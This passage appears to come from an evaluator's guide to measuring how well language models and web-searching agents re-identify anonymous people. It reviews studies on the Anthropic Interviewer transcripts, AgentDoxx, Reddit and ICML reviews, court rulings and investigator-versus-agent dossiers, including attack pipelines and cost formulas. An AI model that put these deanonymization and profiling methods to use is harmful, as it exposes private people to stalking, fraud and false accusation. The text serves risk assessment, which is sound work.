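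| The four other candidates | Average names kept | Author among them | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random researchers | 1.82 | 84.1% | 36% |
| Researchers on similar topics, from Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 61.6% | 39% |
| Researchers on similar topics, from OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51.5% | 56% |

Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are both databases of research papers, and Gloire and Mitra think OpenAlex supplied closer matches. The model did no better than chance on the OpenAlex candidates. An evaluator should therefore report how similar the candidates are as well as how many there are. In the invented hospital survey, a manager choosing among twenty nurses on one ward might have a harder task than you would expect with so few candidates.

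Real platforms also contain impersonators. *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (2015) identifies them as a basic limit on matching people between sites such as Facebook and Twitter. It found that achieving high reliability greatly reduced recall, even with names, usernames, locations and photos to compare.

### Targets who are not in the pool

In all the results from Lermen and colleagues described so far, every target had a match in the pool. A real attacker usually can't assume this. For instance, most people with a LinkedIn profile have no Hacker News account.

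Let *π* be the share of targets who are in the pool. Three rates describe the attack:

*T* = the share of targets in the pool whom the attack matches correctly, which is its recall

*W* = the share of targets in the pool whom it matches to the wrong person

*F* = the share of targets outside the pool for whom it names anyone at all, which is always a false alarm

With *n* targets, *πn* are in the pool and (1 − *π*)*n* are not. The attack therefore makes *πnT* correct matches, *πnW* wrong matches and (1 − *π*)*nF* false alarms. Precision is the number of correct matches divided by the total of all three, and *n* cancels:

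precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *T* is 50%, *W* is 3% and *F* is 2%, and that the attacker has 10,000 targets:

| Targets in the pool | Correct matches | Wrong matches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 300 | 0 | 94% |
| One in ten | 500 | 30 | 180 | 70% |
| One in a hundred | 50 | 3 | 198 | 20% |

The attack is the same in every row, with 50% recall. In the last row, four out of five identifications are wrong. To restore precision to 90% there without losing recall, the attacker would have to cut false alarms from one in 50 to about one in 3,900.

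The same calculation shows how much the LinkedIn result depends on every target having an account. At 99% precision, the attack made wrong matches for about 0.4% of targets. If it also wrongly matched 0.4% of people without an account, and only one target in a hundred had one, precision would fall to about 53%. The real figure would probably be lower, because wrong matches are more likely when the right account isn't in the pool to rank above a stranger's similar account, as it usually does.

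Lermen and colleagues studied this problem by expanding the Reddit time split with 5,000 people who had no match. They left out the attack's tournament, because ranking targets against each other would have made the calculation invalid. They report that recall stayed at 9% or more at 90% precision, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that the attack would still work where very few people can be identified.

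The test was too small to show 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match. With 9% recall, that precision requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. A single false alarm among 5,000 people would reduce precision to about 4%, so the attack must have given none at that cut-off. But zero false alarms in 5,000 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 0.06%, which would reduce precision to only 1.5%. Read cautiously, the experiment supports 90% precision when at least about 6% of targets have a match. Confirming it for one in 10,000 would take around three million unmatched targets without a false alarm.

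A later benchmark, *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026), includes outsiders from the start. It tested whether a chatbot company could link anonymous conversations to users it already knew. On the WildChat dataset, the best attacks correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of known users, while wrongly linking at least one for 10% of outsiders. If one anonymous user in ten were known to the company, it would correctly identify at most about 10% of the users it named. The attacks did better on conversations with coding assistants, correctly linking 50–75% of known users while still wrongly linking 10% of outsiders. With the same one-in-ten assumption, at most 36–45% of the users named would be correctly identified, but the test had only about 30 known users.

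### The strength of the baseline

One objection to the large gains is that the comparisons were unfair to the classical attack. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed it for tables of ratings. In the LinkedIn test, it instead used 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone knows a programming language or has worked at a certain company. In the Reddit time split, it used only the list of communities each person posted in. The film test was meant to be fairer, since both methods used the same films, ratings and dates. But a language model had guessed the ratings, and the language model's final check also used the full text of the profiles.

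The objection has some force. On the original Netflix data, which suit the classical attack, Ko and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a clear lead only when the attacker knew just two ratings. Classical methods can also score much higher than 0.1% on text. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) compared the writing style of 100,000 bloggers without using a language model. According to a blog post about the work, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the program picked the right author about 20% of the time when it always gave an answer. When it answered only if confident, it correctly identified 10% of authors, and over 80% of its answers were right. That pool was larger than the one from Hacker News, although long blog posts probably reveal more about a person's writing style than short comments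 do.

There are also stronger candidates for the Reddit baseline. In *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise when two samples of social media activity come from the same author. It worked well even with small samples from accounts it had not seen in training, but Lermen and colleagues did not compare their system with it. In Pham and colleagues' test on WildChat, a simple classifier that counted four-character sequences matched or slightly beat Google's embeddings when the attacker allowed few false acceptances.

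A better baseline would reduce the measured uplift but probably not eliminate it. Even if a good classical program performed as well as embedding search, reasoning would still add 28 points of recall at 90% precision in the LinkedIn test, and reasoning with calibration would add 29 in the Reddit time split. These are safer estimates of uplift than the full system's leads of 54 and 67 points over the adapted Netflix attack.

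Even that smaller gain may not carry over to other text. Pham and colleagues had language models re-rank the proposed matches and saw no improvement in preliminary experiments. The median WildChat conversation contained only 45 words from the user, so the models may have had too little to reason about.

### Memorized posts

The models may also have seen the test material in training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. The problem is most serious for accounts whose public biographies linked to the matching profile, because a model may have learned the answer from that link in training even though the test leaves it out.

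Their main reply is that more reasoning effort improved the results, which suggests that memory can't explain everything. This is weak evidence, because extra effort made no difference at 90% precision in the LinkedIn test, and longer reasoning might also help a model recall what it has read. Memory is a less likely explanation for the results of the Reddit time split, where the models that chose and ranked the matches saw short lists of traits instead of the original comments.

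The researchers also argue that memorization would not make the threat less real, since an attacker could exploit it too. That is true for people whose posts are in the training data, but an evaluator checking whether a hospital can safely release its staff survey needs results that apply to text that no model was trained on.

Gloire and Mitra tested models on scientific papers published after the models' training data ended. The models can't have memorized those papers, though they may have been trained on the authors' earlier work. Given five candidates who worked on similar topics, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Gloire and Mitra also report that the model was almost four times as accurate as human researchers, who were right 11% of the time. But the human researchers scored well below chance, so their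 results are a poor baseline.

To check for memorization, an evaluator can show the model each stripped profile without candidates or search tools, ask who it describes, and report separately on any targets it names correctly. The evaluator can also compare recall on posts from before and after the model's training cutoff, using people who post about equally often in both periods. If recall is much lower on the newer posts, results on the older posts overstate what the model could do with a dataset that has never been public.

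## Testing agents that search the open web

Someone trying to identify the author of an anonymous text rarely has a list of candidates that is sure to include the author. They usually have only the text and a search engine. An agent that searches the web must infer what kind of person wrote the text, choose its own queries, find pages about real people and decide whether any of them fits. Testing such an agent therefore includes the collection of auxiliary data, which tests with a fixed pool of candidates leave out. Practical obscurity depends mostly on how hard that data is to collect.

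Results from tests on the open web are harder to interpret than those from a fixed pool. Pages appear and vanish and search engines change their rankings, so nobody can rerun the same test a year later. The web-searching agent in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* relied on opaque search systems, so Lermen and colleagues could not separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. Their agent also gave one final answer per target, which yields a single pair of precision and recall figures instead of recall at several levels of precision. If the target is truly anonymous, there may be no ground truth to check the agent's answer against.

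### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI tool had conducted with professionals about how they use AI. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. Anthropic had redacted some details. When a researcher warned the company that some participants were identifiable, it replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." In at least five studies since then, researchers have tried to identify the participants.

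Li (2026), the researcher who warned Anthropic, studied only the interviews with scientists in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. The interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. A language model picked out 24 transcripts that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for the publications and rated its confidence in each match. Its confidence was "very high" for seven matches, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Some of the six were theses, which have one author and so identify the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrows the choice to a few people. Li rejected the seventh match because the interviewee's main project still seemed to be under review. Once that paper is published, the agent may be able to identify the interviewee from the same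 transcript.

Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. The other two did not fit everything in the transcripts. Ko and colleagues used a different agent on the scientists' interviews and found six matches. For one, the agent matched an interviewee's research philosophy to nearly identical wording on a public profile. Readers can't tell whether these six are the same people as Li's, because both teams kept the identities secret.

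Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, surveyed all 1,250 transcripts. In the first pass, their agent gave a confident answer for 124 transcripts, or 9.9%. Of these answers, 61 named a person, 60 pointed to the Anthropic dataset, which the agent had found online, and three pointed to businesses. Wen and Li then ran the attack up to four times on each of the 61 transcripts where the agent had named a person, and kept a match if the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. They also rechecked the 60 dataset answers and tried a second attack that never asks for an identity. This left 43 matches. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53 in the same transcripts, using a rule that also accepts a small group of people, such as a paper's co-authors.

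| Study | Matches | Share of transcripts selected for the attack | Share of the 125 scientists | Share of all 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 6 | 25% of 24 | 4.8% | – |
| Lermen and colleagues | 9 | 27% of 33 | 7.2% | – |
| Ko and colleagues | 6 | – | 4.8% | – |
| Wen and Li | 43 | – | – | 3.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 53 | – | – | 4.2% |

A headline could therefore accurately put the risk at 27% or 3.4%. The 25% and 27% figures apply to scientists who discussed work they had probably published, so they are most relevant to a research institute about to release interviews with its own staff. The 3.4% figure applies to professionals in general, most of whom have no publications to match. None of these percentages measures recall, because nobody knows how many participants could have been identified.

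The matches are also uncertain. No participant has confirmed one, and a person checking a match compares the same details that led the agent to it. Those details are strong evidence when an unusual method, a timeline and a team structure all match one thesis. They are much weaker evidence for a freelance 3D artist, for example, because many people fit that description and the right one may have no web page.

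Repeating the attack removes unstable answers, but an agent can also be consistently wrong. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 who wrote each Reddit comment in a set, five times per comment and without web search. The model gave the same name all five times for 32.6% of the comments and the correct name all five times for 25%, so about 23% of its unanimous answers were wrong. The figure for web agents could be higher or lower, but an evaluator should not treat agreement between runs as ground truth.

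Li and colleagues also measured how much the outcome depends on the day and the model. They repeated attacks on 17 transcripts with each of three models. The outcome changed in three of 51 cases when both attacks took place on the same day, and in four of 51 when they were months apart. The transcripts had been rewritten to protect the interviewees and the attacks rarely succeeded, so most of the apparent stability probably comes from repeated failures. The choice of model mattered more. On 53 transcripts with names and similar identifiers masked, GPT-5.4-mini found 40 people and GPT-5.1 found 26, both using the same company's search tool. Gemini-3-Flash found 27, but with a different search engine, so its result reflects both the model and the search.

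### Online profiles and old search logs

Lermen and colleagues had firmer ground truth for their tests on online profiles, because the users had revealed their identities. They tested the agent on the 338 Hacker News users who had linked to LinkedIn and on two small groups from Reddit: academics whose usernames contained their real names, and software engineers who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get résumé advice. A language model removed direct identifiers before the agent saw the profiles.

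| Group | Targets | Correct | Wrong | No name given | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Engineers on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |

(The Hacker News outcomes add up to 337.)

The agent found far fewer of the engineers, probably because many of them discussed their careers in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project. Its 90% precision on this group is very uncertain, since nine correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. All three groups had also been open about their identities, so the measured recall is probably too high, as in the LinkedIn test. Another weakness of such tests is that the page that reveals the answer may still be online. Evaluators have to keep it out of the search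 results, or the agent may look up the identifying information that the test was supposed to have removed.

Ko and colleagues used the AOL search logs, in which two reporters had identified Thelma Arnold in 2006. They looked for users with more than 200 queries and some sign of where they lived, and removed those who had searched for their own name or pasted in a résumé. They then selected 40 users who had repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web access read each user's search history and tried to identify the person. Ko and colleagues accepted only names they could support with public evidence themselves, and ten names met that standard.

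They report ten as a count and not as a success rate because they do not know how many of the users could be found. The 25% is also a poor guide to the risk for other AOL users, because the 40 were a small group chosen for being distinctive. They report that about 1.6 million histories passed the first filter, which can't be right because AOL released 21 million queries, so at most about 105,000 people can have made more than 200 each. The agent might have identified more users in 2006, since many pages that would have helped it must have disappeared in the roughly twenty years since.

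The same team's agent had less success with ordinary chatbot conversations. A language model chose 30 of 1,916 ChatGPT sessions that seemed relevant to privacy, and the agent identified one person from them. The logs came from the researchers' own group of at most 12 users, so they could check that the person named was a member. Most of these studies have a weaker check. But with so few possible users, an agent that had worked out the affiliation would already have been close to identifying someone.

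None of these experiments tested a person with a search engine on the same targets, so they measure what an agent can do but not how much of that is uplift.

### AgentDoxx

When an agent fails to identify the person in a real anonymous transcript, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent missed the person or the person could not be found. Wen and Li built the AgentDoxx benchmark, published in October 2026, so that every transcript has a known answer. They began with 822 people who had posted about themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit community where people describe their work or lives and take questions, and who had linked to at least one web page that still worked. A language model listed facts about each person from those pages. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview, modelled on the Anthropic interviews, in which the person answers eight questions about using AI at work. It included the facts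 in the answers but described employers and publications instead of naming them. Two other models flagged transcripts with explicit identifiers or errors for human review. Wen and Li also removed all personal names.

Thirty people tried to tell 50 synthetic interview transcripts from 50 real ones, and 49.3% of their judgements were right, about the same as guessing. But a synthetic interview can sound natural and still contain more identifying detail than a real one. GPT-5.4-mini was instructed to include as many of the listed facts as would fit without spoiling the conversation, and just over half of them appeared. Real participants had no such list, and Anthropic had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous.

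Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model set to a particular level of reasoning effort, with or without web search. Those with search could make up to ten searches, all through the same service, which makes the comparison between models fairer than in the earlier studies. The searches excluded results from r/IAmA. The five best configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so a company could not remove the capability by restricting its own model.

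More reasoning improved accuracy. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 38.9% with no reasoning to 48.1% at its highest setting, and GPT-5 Mini rose from 24.8% to 38.7%. Across models, however, time spent did not predict accuracy well. The five best configurations were nearly equally accurate, but their average time per transcript ranged from 41 to 258 seconds.

These scores are slightly inflated. A model could suggest several people, and the answer counted as correct if any of them was right. The scoring program also accepted names with similar spellings, so "David Mills" would count as "David Miller".

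The much larger problem is that all 822 people had sought public attention and had a web page about themselves. Journalists, filmmakers and company founders make up 43% of the sample. Wen and Li warn against reading their results as an estimate for the general population, and their own survey supports the warning, since they could verify matches for only 3.4% on the real Anthropic transcripts. The two figures aren't directly comparable because that survey used a different model and a strict verification rule, but most of its participants were ordinary professionals, and nobody had checked in advance whether they had a public footprint.

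Results also varied by occupation. Counting only confident answers, the average configuration identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. Wen and Li think this is because a professor's university, field and publications point to one person, while an actor shares credits with large casts. The test's design may also have contributed, since the actors' interviews contained only a quarter of the facts on their lists, compared with 44% for journalists.

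### Discovery and corroboration

Suppose an interviewee mentions a career in radio and a book about lighthouses. An agent might search for those topics, find a name on one of the pages, and then search for that name. Wen and Li call this discovery. Another agent might guess the right name and search for it before seeing it on any page, in which case the search serves as corroboration.

Models with similar scores differed greatly in this respect. Kimi K3 identified 19.1% of the interviewees by discovery and 22.4% by corroboration, and GLM-5.3 Flash was almost evenly divided as well. For GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting and both Gemini models, discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration. (In the remaining successes, the agent never searched for the name at all.)

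To check this interpretation, Wen and Li switched off search for the two open-weight models. Kimi K3 still identified 81% of the people it had corroborated, but only 25% of those it had discovered. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 80% and 18%. Removing the search tool would therefore prevent most discoveries but few of the other identifications.

Finding the right page was the main obstacle. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the agent identified them 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53.3% of the interviewees. The 91.2% figure overstates how well the agent recognises someone it doesn't already know, because an agent that suspects a person from memory can search for their name and will usually find a page containing it.

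An experiment with news articles supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a GPT-4.1 agent listed possible authors for each of 1,000 articles. A list of 20 names included the true author 1.2% of the time when the agent used web search and the model's own knowledge, and 78.1% of the time when the researchers gave it a database of journalists and samples of their writing. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer agents search much better. But an evaluator who supplies the database has already done most of what an attacker would need to do, so the resulting score is weak evidence of how well attackers would do if they had to build the database themselves.

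### Confidence labels as a filter

Agents on the open web make many wrong guesses, but an attacker who keeps only the confident ones could get a short, mostly reliable list of names without checking any by hand. In AgentDoxx, each model labelled its candidates by confidence. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all candidates were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those labelled "high" or "very high". Kimi K3's confident answers still covered 39.4% of the transcripts.

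The labels mean different things for different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 97% of the candidates it labelled "very high" but only 44% of those it labelled "high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right for 99% of its "very high" candidates with search but only 55% without it. Kimi K3 stayed reliable without search by making fewer confident claims. The evaluator has to measure the precision of each label for each model, and do so again whenever the tools change.

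Precision is also likely to fall when many targets have no public page, just as it falls in a fixed pool when many targets have no match. Wen and Li's survey of the real transcripts gives a rough idea of the size of the drop. The agent confidently named 61 people in the first pass, and the published counts imply that between 31 and 42 of them (51% to 69%) passed verification. Some of the rejected names may have been right and some of the accepted ones wrong, and the model was different. Still, these figures give reason to doubt that a filter with 95% precision on AgentDoxx would have the same precision on a set of patient interviews.

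### Identification from memory

Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the AgentDoxx interviewees without searching. This is parametric recall, meaning the models relied on what they had learned in training. Desai and colleagues showed in November 2026 that newer models can identify an author this way from a single piece of writing. Their main test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One author, who had helped run the conference, carried out this part alone so that the others never saw the reviews. Without web access, tools or a list of names, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

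The model can't have memorized the answers, so it must have recognized the reviewers from their other writing and their interests. But the task was narrowed by the fact that machine-learning researchers write the reviews for this conference, which limits the realistic candidates to thousands of people, most of whom publish regularly.

Desai and colleagues also tested the models on 1,258 recent Reddit comments. Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 31% of them, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Fable 5.2's success rate was 69% for comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same community over the past year, and 2% for comments by people with none. A username is not a real identity, so these results count as re-identification only if something else connects the account to a person.

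Evaluators can measure a model's familiarity with a person before the test. The researchers showed the model only a name or username and asked it to rate how well it knew that person, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted success better than the number of posts did. Evaluators can use these ratings to report results separately for well-known and obscure targets, because a few prolific writers may account for most of the successes in a combined result.

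The boundary between the groups can move with the amount of reasoning a model uses. When Fable 5.2 used little reasoning, it recognised about 8% of comments from slightly familiar Reddit accounts, compared with 38% when it used the maximum. This result comes from only 19 accounts.

AgentDoxx probably understates this kind of risk in one respect. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the interviews, so they contain facts about the interviewees but not their own phrasing. A real transcript contains both, and a model could use either to recognise the speaker.

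### Swiss court decisions

The best-known reassuring result comes from *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), a study done with Switzerland's highest court, which removes the parties' names from its rulings before publishing them. The researchers gave language models 7,673 rulings from 2019 and asked who the anonymised people were. The court checked the plausible answers, since only it knew the names. The models identified one person. When the researchers tried GPT-4 on the 50 most promising rulings, it answered that the text did not contain the person's name.

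The models did much better at identifying famous people than parties to Swiss court cases. When Nyffenegger and colleagues removed the names from Wikipedia biographies, GPT-4 had at least part of the right name among its five guesses 71% of the time. Its training data included text about these people, whereas little has been written about most of the court parties.

A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that the models had failed because they lacked evidence. Nyffenegger and colleagues had identified the people in seven rulings by comparing the rulings with newspaper reports. No model could name any of the seven unaided. The researchers then built a searchable collection of nearly 2,000 articles, about half of them unrelated to the cases, and gave GPT-4 the five most relevant passages for each ruling. It identified five of the seven people, though it gave the full name only once.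 The researchers had collected many of the relevant articles by searching for the person's name, which an attacker would not have known.

The 2023 result is a poor guide to the current risk because those models could not search the web and most were far smaller than today's. Agents can now search for the newspaper reports, though AgentDoxx suggests they would often fail to find them. Many of the people in these rulings are also far less visible online than the AgentDoxx interviewees, so the current success rate could be anywhere from one in several thousand to a substantial share of the cases that reached the press. The court could measure the rate by giving an agent with web search a sample of recent rulings and checking the names it returns against the court's files.

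## Comparing models with people on cost and skill

If the Swiss court ran that test, it would learn how many people an agent can identify from the court's rulings. To tell how much of the danger came from the model, it would also need to know how many of those people a journalist with a search engine could have identified anyway.

An attack's score can mislead even professional statisticians if they don't compare it with what a simpler method would achieve. In 2018 the US Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 release, assuming an attacker who already knew each respondent's age, sex and address. The attack inferred race and ethnicity for 85% of respondents with an average precision of 75%. The Bureau concluded that the release fell short of its privacy standards and adopted stronger protection for the 2020 census. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification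 Attack*, showed that guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the respondent's block reaches the same precision on data with the new protection. Much of the Bureau's 75% therefore reflected neighbours' tendency to share a race and ethnicity. The attack was attribute inference, but an identification rate can mislead in the same way without such a comparison.

A classical linkage program is a suitable comparison for tables. For prose and web searches, the realistic alternative to a model is usually a person, who can read, follow a hunch and recognise an inside joke. Evaluators can compare a model working alone with people working alone, which shows whether it could replace them and at what price. They can also give the model to some people and withhold it from others, which shows how much it helps them, or uplift in the strict sense. The results can differ. A manager with a model might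 outperform the model alone by remembering who was on duty on a certain night, or might do worse by rejecting its correct answers. Nearly all the published comparisons in this field are between models alone and people alone.

### Private investigators against an agent

The most informative comparison is *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (December 2026), in which Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. The agent starts with the person's name and enough detail to tell them apart from namesakes, so the study is better evidence about the cost of investigating a known person than about re-identification.

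For the comparison, the researchers hired three professional private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers, covering family, relationships, where they lived and other personal details. The table combines results reported by Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать*, a Russian news article about the study, with a last row calculated from them:

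| | Investigators | Agent, small budget | Agent, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per volunteer | $284 | $16 | $70 |
| Questions answered correctly | 55% | about 55% | 78% |
| Cost per correct answer | $41 | $2.30 | $7.10 |

The main result is that the agent matched the investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost, $16 compared with $284. Raising the agent's budget from $16 to $70 produced about three more correct answers per volunteer, at roughly $19 each. These additional answers cost much more than the agent's first answers but less than half as much as the investigators' answers. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators answered.

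The investigators had about four hours per volunteer and could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. They might have been slower or less accurate without AI, so their results are not a no-AI baseline. But they could not interview anyone, visit places or use certain offline sources, so the test left out some of the work clients pay investigators for. The sample was also small, with seven volunteers who each accounted for about a dozen questions, so one person with an unusually sparse online record could noticeably lower a score.

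The factor of 18 also depends on wages. If a criminal group could find people who worked as well as the investigators for $4 an hour, four hours of their time would cost $16 and the agent would save nothing. Such people may be hard to find, but some fraud does use cheap labour. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) compared AI agents with workers in scam centres and found that moderately sized open-source models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90%. The scams were run in a synthetic environment and are a different task from re-identification, but the result suggests that agents can undercut even poorly paid workers.

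### The volunteers' dossiers

Paleka and colleagues also had the agent write dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs and completed a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Respondents rated the accuracy of their dossiers at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and about 80% found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to discover. One learned that the agent had worked out a home address from the domain name of a family e-mail account. Another recognised evidence of an affair in the overlapping dates of two relationships.

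The volunteers also estimated how long a person would need to produce a comparable dossier, and their median answer was 30 hours. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news article from 爱范儿, values that time at about $2,200 at the investigators' rate, which is 22 times the cost of the dossier. But few people know how long it takes to investigate someone, and a volunteer startled by a long, intimate dossier may guess high. The investigators' four hours of work were measured, but on a narrower task. Treating 30 hours as the time an agent saves would be a mistake until someone has paid investigators to write a few of these dossiers from scratch.

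Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake, yet assessors who reviewed 20 dossiers in detail judged about 3% of the statements false and could not settle another 2%. These figures are compatible because the dossiers are long. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one false one. Some mistakes were harmless, such as mistaking the family cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. But 爱范儿 reports that the assessors thought 13% of the false statements could cause serious harm. In one case, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements.

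The study has some bearing on re-identification because profiling known people is one way to build auxiliary data. Suppose an outsider wants to match the anonymous responses in the invented hospital survey to its 9,000 staff. Profiling all of them would cost about $2.6 million at the investigators' price and $144,000 at the agent's. Profiling a ward's 20 nurses would cost $5,680 or $320. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) reports a cost of less than $3 for a comprehensive profile using Gemini 2.5 Pro, though a cheaper profile may contain fewer of the details needed for a match. The outsider would still have to match the profiles to the responses, and the staff's online traces might have nothing in common with what they wrote about working conditions.

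The agent also found anonymous accounts belonging to some of the volunteers, which is the kind of re-identification a stalker would attempt. The comparison with the investigators didn't measure this separately, so the factor of 18 may not apply to it.

### Profiling pseudonymous accounts

Earlier comparisons used pseudonymous accounts but only measured attribute inference. In *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), people read the comments of 520 Reddit users and recorded attributes such as location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess matched about 85% of these labels, and the researchers estimated that the models took 1/240 of the time and 1/100 of the cost that people needed. The human labels were also the ground truth, so no model could have outscored the people. The study therefore shows that a 2023 model could reproduce most of the human labels at very low cost, but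 not whether the model or the people were more accurate.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system that also collects the posts itself. One agent plans the work, a second retrieves a user's posts, a third extracts personal details from them, and a fourth removes duplicates and contradictions. The researchers ran it on 250 Reddit users, who had an average of 857 posts and comments each. They report that it is more than 120 times faster than human profilers and 50 times cheaper.

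According to the 2025 version of the paper by Du and colleagues, the factor of 120 comes from comparing about 30 seconds of processing with an estimated hour of human work. If a practised reader could skim an account in 15 minutes, the factor would be only 30. The model would still be much faster, but an evaluator who used 120 in a risk estimate would be wrong by a factor of four.

Two of the researchers also checked 1,000 of AutoProfiler's inferences about the Reddit users by hand. They agreed with every inference the system rated above 3 on its five-point confidence scale. This shows that the confident inferences follow from the posts, but they could still be false. Du and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about Seattle like a local without ever having lived there. They left out a component that would find the user's name, partly for ethical reasons and partly because its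 answers would be hard to evaluate. Their cost figures therefore cover only the first part of a re-identification attack.

### What a correct identification costs

The best cost data for a complete attack come from Lermen and colleagues, who ran a web-searching agent on Hacker News profiles. The agent's model fees were $1 to $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

An investigator charging $72 an hour would have to finish each profile in between 50 seconds and about three minutes to match the agent's cost. CyberScoop quotes the researchers as saying the tools do in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, so the agent is almost certainly cheaper. But nobody has timed investigators on these profiles or counted how many they would identify. An investigator who found people the agent missed might still be worth the extra money to a client interested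 in only one person.

Model fees are also only part of what an attacker pays:

cost per correct identification = (*B* + *NM* + *AV* + *WE*) / *C*

where *B* is the cost of building the agent, *N* the number of targets, *M* the model fee per target, *A* the number of names the agent gives, *V* the cost of checking a name, *W* the number of wrong names the attacker acts on, *E* what each of them costs the attacker, and *C* the number of correct identifications.

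The agent named 251 people, 25 of them wrongly. Suppose, with invented prices, that building it takes $3,000 of a programmer's time, and that an assistant paid $30 an hour needs ten minutes to check a name and always catches the mistakes. Checking then costs $5 per name, and no wrong names remain to act on:

| Costs included | Cost per correct identification |
|---|---|
| Model fees | $1.50–$6 |
| Model fees and checking | $7–$12 |
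| Model fees, checking and building the agent | $20–$25 |
| All three, with 100 times as many targets | $7–$12 |

A broker with tens of thousands of targets can practically ignore the cost of building the agent, because it is spread across all of them. A stalker with one target would have to bear the full cost, and so will depend on a ready-made chatbot. Checking the results stays expensive at any scale, and at the lower model price it costs more than three times as much as the model.

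Whether an attacker checks the names depends on *E*. Checking all 251 names costs $1,255 and catches 25 mistakes, or about $50 per mistake. An attacker who loses less than that by acting on a wrong name saves money by not checking. A scammer probably loses almost nothing, while a background-check company that might face a lawsuit has a reason to pay for checks. The attacker's calculation doesn't include the harm to the 25 people wrongly named, which is another reason for evaluators to count them separately.

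The cost comparison can also depend on how researchers configure the agent. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent that looks for security holes in computer networks. They found similar numbers of holes, but one cost $18 an hour and the other $59. The average American penetration tester earns about $60 an hour, so ARTEMIS would cost less than a third as much as a professional or almost the same, depending on which version an evaluator tested. Hourly rates don't measure the cost per hole found, because an agent and a professional may find different numbers of holes in an hour. For re-identification, too, the useful figure is the cost per correct identification, and evaluators should look for the cheapest configuration that works, because an attacker would do the same.

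### Motivated intruder tests

Statistical offices were asking people to try to re-identify data long before language models could do it. In a motivated intruder test, competent people without special skills make this attempt before the data is released. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommended such tests in a 2012 code of practice, which describes the intruder as someone who starts without prior knowledge and has no specialist hacking skills or equipment, but takes all reasonable steps to identify people in the data.

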